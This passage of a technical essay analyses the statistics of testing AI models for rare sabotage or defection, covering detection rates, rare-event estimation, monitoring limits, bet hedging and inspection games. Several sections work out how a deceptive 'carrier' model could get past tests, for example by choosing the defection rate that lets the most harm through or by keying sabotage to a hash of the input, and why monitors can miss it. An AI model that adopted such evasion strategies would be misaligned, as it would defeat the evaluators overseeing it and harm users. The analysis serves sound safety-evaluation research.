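An earlier model of testing, from *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), also treats sensitivity as the central quantity. It ranks tests by the severity of the danger they target and gives each level of severity u a detection rate r(u). An evaluation reports the highest level that any test detects. The probability that it misses everything between some level y* and the system's true level y is exp(−∫r(u)du), integrated from y* to y. With a constant rate of 2 per unit of severity, for example, the tests would miss the whole top unit with probability e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. This is the same exponential as in a clean test, with accumulated sensitivity in place of expected failures. Because the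 reported level can never exceed the true one, any error underestimates the danger. The model covers what a system can do, though, not how often it does it.

False alarms mean that a single flag no longer shows that anything is wrong. If graders flag harmless episodes at rate f and never miss harm, they flag an honest model at rate f and a carrier at roughly f + p, so the tester has to tell these two rates apart.

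Over m episodes, the carrier produces about pm extra flags. Luck alone makes the number of false alarms vary, with a standard deviation of about √(fm). To keep the chance of accusing an honest model at 5 per cent, the tester sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the expected number of false alarms. To catch a carrier 90 per cent of the time, its expected count has to lie another 1.28 standard deviations higher. So pm must be at least 2.93 × √(fm), which gives

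m ≈ 8.6 × f/p².

The formula is a standard approximation for cases where the failure rate, p, is much smaller than the false-alarm rate, f. For p = 1 in 100,000 and f = 1 in 1,000, it gives about 86 million episodes. Without false alarms, 300,000 episodes would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Halving p doubles the number of episodes needed when there are no false alarms, but quadruples it when there are.

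The figure of 86 million episodes assumes that the tester knows f exactly. If the tester has to estimate f by running a trusted model through the same test, each model needs about 170 million episodes. The comparison also works only if both models trigger false alarms at the same rate. If one model's slightly odd writing style raises its rate from 0.1 per cent to 0.101 per cent, the difference equals the p that the tester is looking for, and running more episodes will not remove it.

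These figures apply if testers only count the flagged episodes, but they could also read them. In 300,000 episodes from this carrier, there would be about 300 false alarms and three real failures, which is few enough to review carefully. If the reviewers can recognise the three failures, the false-alarm rate after review is close to zero and the smaller requirement applies again. But it is doubtful that they could recognise a security hole that looks like an ordinary programming error.

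### Failures that come in clusters

The formula for a clean test assumes that each episode is an independent chance to see a failure. This assumption is wrong if failures are concentrated in a few tasks and testers run each task many times.

In an invented example, a test runs each of 100 tasks 100 times, giving 10,000 episodes, and a model's overall rate of misbehaviour is one in 10,000. If the model misbehaves at that rate on every task, the chance of a clean test is 37 per cent, as the formula predicts. If it always misbehaves on one task in 10,000 and never on the others, the test catches it only if that kind of task is among the 100. The chance of a clean test is then 99 per cent, which makes the test equivalent to only 100 independent episodes. A model that misbehaves a tenth of the time on one task in 1,000, and never on the others, has the same overall rate but a 90 per cent chance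 of passing, which makes the test equivalent to about 1,000 independent episodes.

Published results don't always allow readers to make this correction. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined selected reports of zero or near-zero results from AI developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic figure counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a Google report on Gemini counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded. None of these counts can be used as a number of independent trials. The paper adds that a reported rate of 0 per cent, without a denominator or a rounding rule, does not establish that there were no failures. Four failures in 1,000 episodes would also round to 0 per cent.

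Angell and colleagues found that rephrasing a harmful request could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had another language model rephrase 309 such requests, 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, the estimated chance rose from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A test that uses only one wording of each request can therefore miss most of the risk, however often the testers repeat it.

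### Estimating rates below 1/m

If the failure rate is far below 1/m, a test of m episodes will nearly always find no failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that finding none cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. To estimate such low probabilities, evaluators need more information from each episode than whether it failed.

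Jones and colleagues get it from each query's elicitation probability, its chance of producing the harmful behaviour. Their forecast for a deployment of n queries has five steps:

1. Draw m evaluation queries from the same source as the deployment queries.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability Q of each one, either by sampling many answers or by computing the probability that the model gives one specified harmful answer.
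3. Convert each Q into a score, −ln(−ln Q), which rises as Q rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to a share of one in n and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of the n queries.

In an invented example, the riskiest 1 per cent of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest 0.1 per cent at least 10⁻⁶. The size of the exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and a straight line in step 4 means that it falls by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 10^(−4.5), or one in 32,000, and the worst in 100,000 about one in 2,400. Testers can therefore use a thousand queries that all gave harmless answers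 to forecast the risk in a much larger deployment.

The method assumes that the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that the maximum of a large sample tends towards under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel by analogy with how regularly language models improve as training grows, and by its fit to their data, but they don't prove that the assumption must hold.

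In their main experiments, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was wrong by 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. The main method came within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. Its forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method, and low forecasts create false confidence. When they used 1,000 evaluation queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

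Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword indicating that information. The forecast for the worst query was off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

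The deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluations. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use would extend the line 1,000 times further than anyone has checked. The forecasts also depend on ten data points, so an unlucky evaluation set can tilt the line. They also assume that users will keep asking the same kinds of question.

Later work has concentrated on the second step, because brute-force sampling takes a lot of computation. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as still at an early stage. Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one thousandth of a failure.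 On five models, estimates from 1,000 such samples per query generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones.

When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, 1.6 per cent of the answers were harmful. When it answered each request 10,000 times using ordinary sampling, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unaltered. It starts many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare behaviour and drop some of the others. Each answer carries a weight, adjusted so that the copying does not bias the estimate. One test used a small story-writing model with about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of writing something toxic.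 Ordinary sampling would produce an average of 0.18 toxic stories in 14,336 samples. Over 40 runs, the better versions of the new method gave average estimates within 5 per cent of the correct figure. However, estimates from single runs varied by more than the quantity being estimated, and the best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. A version guided only by how toxic the unfinished story already looked did worse than ordinary sampling.

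Wu and Hilton studied a different source of rarity, in which the model's output is fixed for each input and only the inputs vary at random. They used tiny models so that they could establish the true probabilities with about four billion samples, then gave each estimation method about 65,000 samples. Importance sampling looked for inputs that produced the rare output. *Activation extrapolation* fitted a distribution to the model's internal activity and calculated how much of its tail would produce the rare output, without needing to find an example. Both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally the better of the two.

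On the same benchmark, however, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that searching for inputs often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs, while the best earlier extrapolation method overestimated their probability. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into likelier steps, just as one chance in 100 million can be split into eight successive chances of one in ten. Its estimates were less biased but more scattered. Which method scored better depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised, and the paper suggests that auditors of catastrophic risk may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

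### If the model chooses at random

The extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues works because some queries are much riskier than others. It uses the moderately risky queries in a small test to estimate how risky the worst queries in a large deployment will be. If a model defected with the same probability on every query, all the scores in step 3 would be equal and there would be no trend to extrapolate.

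Estimating the elicitation probabilities by sampling could even mislead. If a model defects at random in one answer per million, testers who sample 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries would expect to see one defection. The query that produced it would look dangerous only by chance, with an estimated elicitation probability of one in 100, which is 10,000 times the true figure. The estimate for each of the other 9,999 queries would be zero.

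Importance sampling suits this case better because it estimates the chance of a rare answer to a fixed query and doesn't need queries to differ. If p were the same everywhere, a single query would in principle be enough. But the method requires access to the model's weights and a way of making the specific misbehaviour more common. Angell and colleagues altered their models using examples of harmful and harmless answers. For a disposition that nobody has yet seen, testers would have to guess what the examples should look like. The experiments also covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying. In a long programming task, the random choice could occur at any of thousands of points.

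A model could also get its randomness from the input. For instance, it might sabotage a program only if a scrambled function of the request's exact wording gave one particular value out of 10,000. The choice would look random to an observer, but any given request would produce sabotage either always or never. Sampling the same request again would reveal nothing new, and every elicitation probability in a small test would probably be zero. This resembles Wu and Hilton's setting, but finding the right inputs would be extremely hard, because requests that almost trigger the sabotage would look no different from any others. Activation extrapolation avoids that search, but the evidence for it comes from models with no more than four layers.

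The rewording results suggest that the harmful answers measured so far depend heavily on the input, which supports extrapolation for that kind of failure. But these results come from models that usually refuse dangerous requests and occasionally comply, so they provide no evidence about a model that sabotages ordinary work at random. Testers who can see only such a model's behaviour have nothing better than the rule of three. If the sabotage is independent of the input, though, they don't need to find the right tasks, because rerunning a familiar task is as informative as writing a new one.

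## How much harm can follow a clean test?

After 1,000 clean episodes, an evaluator can be fairly confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than three episodes per 1,000. If people use the model a million times, a rate just below that limit would still produce nearly 3,000 harmful acts. But a model with that rate would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of passing the test.

A carrier with a higher expression probability, p, misbehaves more often, so it does more harm if developers release it but is less likely to pass the test. An evaluator who doesn't know p can look for the worst case, the value of p at which the most harm gets past the test. That value depends on whether harm adds up gradually or comes from a single catastrophic act, and on whether anyone would notice in time to withdraw the model.

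The calculations below assume a test of m = 1,000 episodes and a deployment of N = 1,000,000. Unless stated otherwise, they also assume that graders make no mistakes and that p is the same in testing and deployment. The figures for AI models are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

### Harm that adds up

Suppose that each harmful act does a similar, limited amount of damage, as a small fraud would. A carrier commits N·p acts on average if developers release it, and they release it only if it passes the test, which has probability (1 − p)^m. The expected undetected harm is therefore

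H = N·p·(1 − p)^m.

H is largest when its derivative with respect to p is zero, which happens when 1 − p = mp. The worst rate is therefore p = 1/(m + 1), or one in 1,001. At that rate, H is just under N/(e·m), or about 368 acts.

This figure averages two outcomes. At the worst rate, the carrier fails the test 63 per cent of the time and never reaches users. The other 37 per cent of the time, it passes and then commits about 1,000 harmful acts.

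Bishop and Bloomfield derived the same bound for faults in ordinary software in their 1996 paper *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. Programmers find and fix faults that cause frequent failures early, and faults that cause very rare failures add little to the failure rate. After testing for a time t, a single fault can therefore add at most 1/(e·t) to the expected failure rate, whatever its rate. They compared the bound with data from an experiment on three programs with 31 faults in total, and most of the observed times to failure were longer than the minimum the bound predicted.

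Doubling the number of test episodes halves the maximum for this kind of harm. The maximum falls to 37 acts with 10,000 episodes, and to one act with about 368,000.

### A single catastrophic act

If one act would be a catastrophe, the total number of acts matters much less than whether there is at least one. The chance that a carrier passes the test and then acts at least once is

P = (1 − p)^m × [1 − (1 − p)^N].

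For small p this is close to e^(−pm) − e^(−p(m + N)). It is largest when e^(pN) = 1 + N/m, which gives p = ln(1 + N/m)/N. Here p is about seven in a million, and the chance of a catastrophe at that rate is 99 per cent. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, obtained the same result for a software fault that survives testing and later causes a failure.

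| Expression probability | Expected undetected acts | Chance of at least one undetected act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.4 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 368 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 90% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

The worst rate for a catastrophe is much lower than the worst rate for harm that adds up, so an evaluator can't calculate one worst case and use it for both. At one in 1,001, the worst rate for harm that adds up, the chance of a catastrophe is only 37 per cent. At seven in a million, the worst rate for a catastrophe, the expected number of acts is about seven instead of 368. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a 2020 study of autonomous vehicles, warns that the most pessimistic assumptions for one measure of risk may not be the most pessimistic for another, and that borrowing them always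 errs towards optimism.

More testing also helps much less against a catastrophe, at least until the test is about as large as the deployment:

| Test episodes | Worst-case expected acts | Worst-case chance of at least one act |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 368 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 37 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 3.7 | 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 25% |
| 7,000,000 | 0.05 | 5% |

Making the test 100 times as long cuts the expected number of acts by 99 per cent, but lowers the chance of a catastrophe only from 99 to 72 per cent. When the test is as large as the deployment, the worst carrier has an even chance of passing and then an even chance of acting, so the chance of a catastrophe is 25 per cent. Testers need about seven test episodes for every episode of use to reduce that chance to 5 per cent, and about 36 to reduce it to 1 per cent.

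### What the evaluator believed beforehand

These figures assume, before any testing, that the model is certain to be a carrier. An evaluator who starts with only a 10 per cent chance that it is one can divide them by ten, which leaves 37 expected acts or a 9.9 per cent chance of a catastrophe. Bishop and Bloomfield make the same adjustment for software. If a program has a 10 per cent chance of containing a dangerous fault, and its users run it for as long as its testers did, the chance of failure is at most 2.5 per cent. However long they run it, the chance never exceeds 10 per cent.

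A low starting probability therefore reduces the risk more easily than any amount of testing, but it is hard to justify. A developer might point to a good record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that for someone with no other information, the expected chance of success on the next attempt after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten trustworthy models in a row would still leave about an 8 per cent chance that the eleventh was a carrier. They consider even this calculation optimistic, because a new product may differ from its predecessors in ways that matter.

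The evaluator may also have some idea of which rates are likely. Suppose a carrier's rate is equally likely to fall in each of the five tenfold ranges between one in ten and one in a million. The expected number of undetected acts is then 87 instead of 368, and the chance of at least one is 53 per cent instead of 99. Bishop and Bloomfield found the same 4.2-fold difference in expected failures for software whose faults have rates spread evenly over five orders of magnitude. So for harm that adds up, the worst case is only moderately pessimistic.

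Few evaluators could defend a full probability distribution for p. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, a method from software reliability research, uses only the beliefs that an assessor can support with evidence and finds the worst result consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) applies this method to the probability that a program will keep running without failure.

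### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Software engineers were dealing with very low failure rates long before people worried about AI models. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this requirement was not unreasonable, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

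In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check a similar requirement (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers who ran one copy continuously would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

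Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayes' rule. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, a program that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t hours. A billion hours of clean testing would therefore give only an even chance of a billion clean hours in use. By the same formula, an AI model with 1,000 clean episodes has about a 0.1 per cent chance of completing a million more without a harmful act. This figure assumes the model has already passed the test, whereas the 99 per cent calculated earlier is the chance that a carrier both passes the test and then acts, so the two are not directly comparable.

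Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running time. Repairing a fault may introduce a new one, and the only way to rule this out seems to be another long run without failure. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges that it is very hard to demonstrate the highest levels of reliability by statistical testing.

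AI evaluators have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run many test episodes at once. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testing becomes feasible when it runs much faster than real use. A system that received one input a month, and took a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing. They dismissed this exception because flight control software handles about ten inputs a second. Time may not be the obstacle for an AI model, but a test seven times as large as the deployment would still cost more than the service. A model that answers a billion requests a day would need seven billion test episodes for each day of use.

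Someone also has to grade all those episodes. Butler and Finelli noted that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that cheaper computers had made very large simulated tests possible, and that the main doubts had moved to whether the test equipment and the method of judging results could be trusted. They also explained that the strongest claim testing can support depends on the system and on how much evidence its assessors can feasibly collect. They rejected a common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000.

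### Catching harm in use

Developers can also monitor the model after release. Suppose a monitor catches each harmful act with probability d, and developers permanently withdraw the model after the first catch. The average number of harmful acts, including the one caught, is then at most 1/d, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. A monitor that catches one act in ten therefore limits the expected harm to ten acts.

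This limit doesn't depend on p. A carrier that acts once in 10,000 episodes would last about 100,000 episodes before the monitor caught it, and one that acts once in a million would last about ten million. A lower rate delays discovery but does not allow more harm in total. The limit also holds however long the deployment continues, whereas the limit from testing alone grows in proportion to N.

With both a test and a monitor, the expected number of acts is

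(1 − p)^m × [1 − (1 − pd)^N] / d.

If the monitor catches one act in ten, the worst case over all misbehaviour rates is 9.5 acts. Testing alone would need about 39,000 episodes to reach the same worst case. A monitor that catches only one act in 100 still reduces the worst case from 368 acts to 72.

The same amount of grading can limit harm more when developers use it for testing instead of monitoring. If reviewers grade 1,000 test episodes perfectly, the worst case is 368 acts. If they skip the test and grade 1,000 episodes chosen at random from the million in deployment, d is one in 1,000 and the limit is 1,000 acts. Testing is better by a factor of e because it catches some carriers before they have done any harm. Monitoring is better when software can check every episode cheaply, or when users notice the damage and report it.

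Monitoring also has the advantage of observing the model under real conditions. When OpenAI compared its simulated tests with real use, one minor kind of misbehaviour was about 20 times as common in real use. If the same were true of a harmful act, the limit from 1,000 test episodes would rise from 368 acts to about 7,400, but the limit from monitoring would not change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a similar example for self-driving cars. Under its assumptions, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in one setting were equivalent to only about 120 in another, even though the second setting contained fewer adverse scenarios.

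The limit of 1/d holds only if developers respond immediately, and they may be unable to. If the model completes another 100,000 episodes while they investigate, a carrier with a rate of one in 1,000 commits about 100 more acts, compared with about one for a carrier with a rate of one in 100,000. The test removes many of the carriers with high rates, so it is most useful against the models that would do the most harm during a slow response. The limit also assumes that the monitor has the same chance, d, of catching every act. If the monitor cannot recognise a carrier's usual kind of sabotage, d is zero and monitoring provides no limit.

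### Stopping the first act

Withdrawing a model once a monitor catches a harmful act still allows that first act to happen, even if the monitor never misses one. If the first act would be catastrophic, the monitor has to stop it before it takes effect.

Suppose that a monitor stops each attempt with probability d, and that developers withdraw the model the first time this happens. A catastrophe can then happen only if the first attempt gets through, so its probability is at most 1 − d. A monitor that stops nine attempts in ten keeps the risk at or below 10 per cent. Achieving that by testing alone would take about 3.2 million episodes. This limit depends on developers withdrawing the model. If they keep using a carrier with a rate of one in 100,000 after each blocked attempt, it will make about ten attempts over the deployment, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent.

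Another option is to expand the deployment gradually. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", in which each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction about future safety. An AI developer with 1,000 clean episodes who would accept a worst-case risk of at most 5 per cent could release the model for about 145 more episodes. If those were also clean, the next stage could be slightly longer.

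Gradual release limits the risk at each stage but not over the whole deployment. A carrier with a rate of seven in a million still has a 99 per cent chance of passing the original test and acting at some point in the next million episodes, however developers divide those episodes into stages. Gradual release helps only if developers use the early stages for work in which a single act could do less damage, or use the extra time to improve the model or its monitor.

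Littlewood and Strigini also discuss avoiding the problem by designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to depend on near-perfect software. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms. For an AI model, the equivalent would be to withhold any permission that would let it cause a catastrophe in one episode, or to require a person's approval before a potentially catastrophic action takes effect.

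## Is rare random defection a form of bet hedging?

If an AI is tested on 1,000 episodes and then deployed for a million, the most harmful rate of defection is about one in 1,000 if harm adds up across acts, and about seven in a million if a single act is a catastrophe. Biologists explain similarly small fractions of dormant cells as bet hedging, so rare defection may seem to have the same explanation.

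There is a reasonable case for calling rare random defection a form of bet hedging. One set of weights can randomly produce either sound or sabotaged programs, just as one genotype can randomly produce either growing or dormant cells. Success also multiplies in both cases, over years for seeds and over test episodes for a model that carries the tendency to defect, so one total failure can wipe out all earlier success.

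Random variation alone does not meet the definition of bet hedging. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, complain that biologists often invoke diversified hedging for any variation in a trait without first checking whether the variation makes the genotype's success less variable but lower on average.

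Rare defection doesn't obviously do either. If we measure a carrier's success by the number of harmful acts it commits undetected, defecting about one time in 1,000 sacrifices nothing, because that rate has the highest average in the example above. A rate of one in 10,000 looks more like a hedge, because it lowers the average while making the carrier much more likely to pass the test. But harmful acts add up instead of multiplying, so the steadier result brings no long-run advantage.

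Suppose instead that success means leaving descendants. If defection brings a model no extra copies, the best defection rate is zero. An honest model passes every test, while one that occasionally defects at random passes less often and less predictably. Its success is therefore lower on average and more variable, whereas a bet hedger accepts lower average success to make its success less variable. Defection can resemble bet hedging only if it helps a lineage to spread.

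### The long-run success of an AI lineage

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) defines a precise measure of how well a lineage of AI systems spreads. In its model, programs design their own successors. Each program proposes new programs with fixed probabilities, and people decide how much computing power to give its descendants. That amount is the program's fitness. No program recurs, so the possible designs form a branching tree.

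Let Z(s) be the size of a program's lineage after s generations. In each generation, the lineage grows by a factor equal to the average fitness of its current members. The *lineage exponent* is

g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows without limit.

A lineage's exponent is the geometric mean, over generations, of its arithmetic mean fitness within each generation. For example, if a lineage's average fitness alternated between 1 and 4, the lineage would quadruple every two generations and its exponent would be 2. When Harris divides the whole population into two groups, the group with the higher exponent eventually takes over.

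A program's exponent can't be lower than that of any of its descendants, because each descendant's branch is also part of the program's lineage. Exponents can therefore only stay the same or fall along a line of descent. Harris describes the result as winnowing, in which only branches that preserve the original program's exponent keep a share of the population.

The exponent does not always exist. Harris gives the example of a single line of programs whose fitness alternates between spells of 1 and spells of 2. If each spell is far longer than all the earlier ones together, the running geometric mean keeps swinging between 1 and 2 and never converges. Two lines can also have the same exponent but different outcomes. A line with a fitness of t/(t + 1) in generation t has the same exponent as a line with a constant fitness of 1, but its share of the population falls to zero.

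The more serious limit of the comparison with seeds is that Harris's theory contains nothing to hedge against. Each program has a fixed fitness, so there are no good and bad years that affect the whole population. The theory also tracks expected amounts, so a lineage that runs a small risk of total loss only grows a little more slowly. A geometric mean appears in both theories, but in Harris's it reflects the changing membership of a lineage rather than changes in the weather.

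A calculation that is not in the paper shows how much this matters. Suppose a model leaves b copies per generation if it passes a test of 1,000 episodes, and carriers defect on average once in 10,000 episodes. If evaluators test each copy separately and remove only those that fail, the carriers' lineage grows by a factor of about 0.90b per generation, compared with b for an honest lineage. If evaluators instead run one test per generation and remove every carrier after a failure, the factor is zero in about one generation in ten and b in the rest. The lineage then has a 37 per cent chance of lasting ten generations and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 100. Its average growth per generation is the same under both procedures, but its geometric mean fitness is zero under the second.

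Harris shows how a hidden trait could spread without any hedging. In his model, a program's fitness is the sum of its real usefulness and its success in deceiving human evaluators. He assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program has some minimum chance of producing a copy that will only ever copy itself. Ordinary selection for higher average success then drives both usefulness and deception to the highest levels the programs can reach. Harris suggests that allocating computing power by objective task scores, without human judgement, might reduce the deception. He acknowledges that his theory leaves out strategic interaction between lineages and the ways AI systems and people might respond to each other's behaviour.

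### One detected act can remove every copy

Dormant seeds protect a plant lineage against drought. In a defecting model, the rare behaviour instead exposes the lineage to danger, and the common, honest behaviour keeps it safe.

One seed's death also does not harm the other seeds. If each of 1,000 seeds has an independent 1 per cent chance of dying, about ten will die and the lineage is in no danger. Adding seeds makes it safer still. Now suppose that evaluators have an independent 1 per cent chance of catching each of 1,000 copies of a model in a defection, and that the developer withdraws all the copies after the first case. The lineage survives only if every copy escapes, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent, and each additional copy lowers that probability.

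Whether rare random defection resembles bet hedging depends on how the developer responds to a failure. Under a *zero-tolerance rule*, the developer removes every copy of a model after a single observed failure. A developer might instead shut down only the offending copy, or retrain the model slightly and release the result as its successor. The model's lineage could then survive the discovery, much as a plant's lineage survives the loss of a seed. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them, because other people hold copies. The comparison with seeds is therefore better where developers have less control.

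### Shared danger, separate fates

Hedging does little for a large population when individuals' luck is already independent, as the example of eggs in flooded nests showed. Diversified hedging needs a danger that many individuals share and a strategy that makes their fates differ.

In simulations by Haaland and colleagues, animals choose between a constant pay-off of 1.8 and a variable one that is either 0.2 or 3.8, with equal probability. The variable option has the higher average, 2. But if every animal has the same luck and makes only one choice before reproducing, the variable strategy's long-run growth factor is √(0.2 × 3.8), or about 0.87, so the constant strategy wins easily. If each animal has its own luck, a large population of risk-takers averages close to 2 in every generation, so the variable strategy wins.

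The number of choices also matters. When pay-offs add up over a lifetime, five choices are enough to make the two strategies about equally good, even if all the animals share the same luck, because a good meal can make up for a missed one. Under a zero-tolerance test, extra episodes instead put random defection at a greater disadvantage, because each is another chance to be caught and later good behaviour cannot make up for an observed defection.

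Random choice makes a model's copies behave differently. On a given day, one copy may sabotage a program while thousands of others write sound code. But if evaluators judge the copies together, they all stay in use or are all withdrawn, even though they behaved differently.

Hedging can help in one setting even when individuals' luck is independent. *Evolutionary bet-hedging in structured populations* (Overton and Sharkey, 2021) models a population in which a randomly chosen individual dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. Variation between individuals noticeably favours the steadier type only when there are few competitors, whereas variation that affects a whole generation alike favours it however many neighbours compete.

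For example, suppose one type always has a fitness of 1 and the other has 0 or 2 with equal probability. By their formula, the steady type wins a contest between one individual of each type two thirds of the time. With 50 of each, its chance is only about 50.25 per cent. A developer's choice of the next model from two or three candidates is more like the smaller contest. But this doesn't support random defection, because the steady candidate in such a contest is the honest model.

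### What sets the rate

In Cohen's seed model, the best fraction of seeds to keep dormant rises as bad years become more frequent. The most harmful rate of defection depends instead on the size of the test and, when the harm is a single catastrophe, also on the length of the deployment.

One could try to rescue the comparison by treating inspections as the bad years. Suppose that in some periods evaluators inspect everything and remove each copy that defects, but leave the other copies alone. In the remaining periods, a share q of the total, each defecting copy multiplies Y-fold, perhaps by stealing computing power. Honest copies simply persist. This is Cohen's model with defection in place of germination, and his formula gives the best share of copies to defect as

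g* = (qY − 1)/(Y − 1).

If Y is 10 and half the periods are free of inspection, the best share is 44 per cent. With the same Y, the best share is zero when 10 per cent of periods are free of inspection, one in 10,000 at 10.009 per cent, and about one in 90 at 11 per cent. The other way to get a very low rate is for evaluators to inspect nearly every period while a successful defection multiplies a copy many thousandfold. So even under conditions that suit the biological theory, hedging would usually produce frequent defection or none.

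### An evaluator responds

Droughts don't become more common when more seeds germinate, but an evaluator who keeps finding sabotage will probably inspect more, and one who finds none may decide that inspections are a waste of money. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents this kind of problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. According to the paper, game theorists began studying such situations in the 1960s for arms control and disarmament, and later applied the same methods to auditing and environmental surveillance.

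In the simplest version, a violator gains G if the violation escapes inspection and loses L if the inspector catches it. An inspection costs k. It catches any violation and prevents the resulting harm h, which is greater than k. In each cell below, the inspector's pay-off comes first.

| | Violator complies | Violator violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | −k, 0 | −k, −L |
| Inspector does not check | 0, 0 | −h, G |

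No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the inspector always checks, the violator will comply, which makes checking pointless. If the inspector then stops checking, violating becomes worthwhile again. In the only stable outcome, both choose at random. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose that the inspector checks with probability i and the violator violates with probability v. For the violator to have no reason to prefer either choice, the expected gain from violating must be zero:

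(1 − i)G − iL = 0, so i = G/(G + L).

For the inspector, the cost of a check must equal the harm it prevents on average:

k = vh, so v = k/h.

If reviewing a program costs 10 cents and undetected sabotage costs $1,000, the equilibrium violation rate is one in 10,000. If the violator loses 99 times as much when caught as it gains otherwise, the inspector checks one program in 100. (These figures are invented.)

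Each side's rate depends on the other side's pay-offs. A harsher penalty reduces how often the inspector has to check, but the violation rate stays the same. Cheaper inspections reduce violations. The equilibrium violation rate is low because a higher rate would make it worthwhile to inspect everything, not because rare violations are the most profitable, since the violator makes no profit on average.

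In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) applies the same reasoning to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Passengers who don't buy a ticket save the fare but risk a fine. At equilibrium, the inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine, and the rate of fare dodging is the cost of a check divided by the fine. With invented figures of €3 for the fare, €60 for the fine and €1.50 for each check, inspectors would check 5 per cent of passengers and 2.5 per cent would travel without paying.

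The theory also implies that fines should exactly cover the cost of inspections. In 1997, however, Munich's city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, even though the inspection rate was close to the predicted one. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time, and that the inspectors did not allow enough for differences in when and how often people travelled. A good estimate of the inspection rate was therefore not enough to predict how well the inspections worked.

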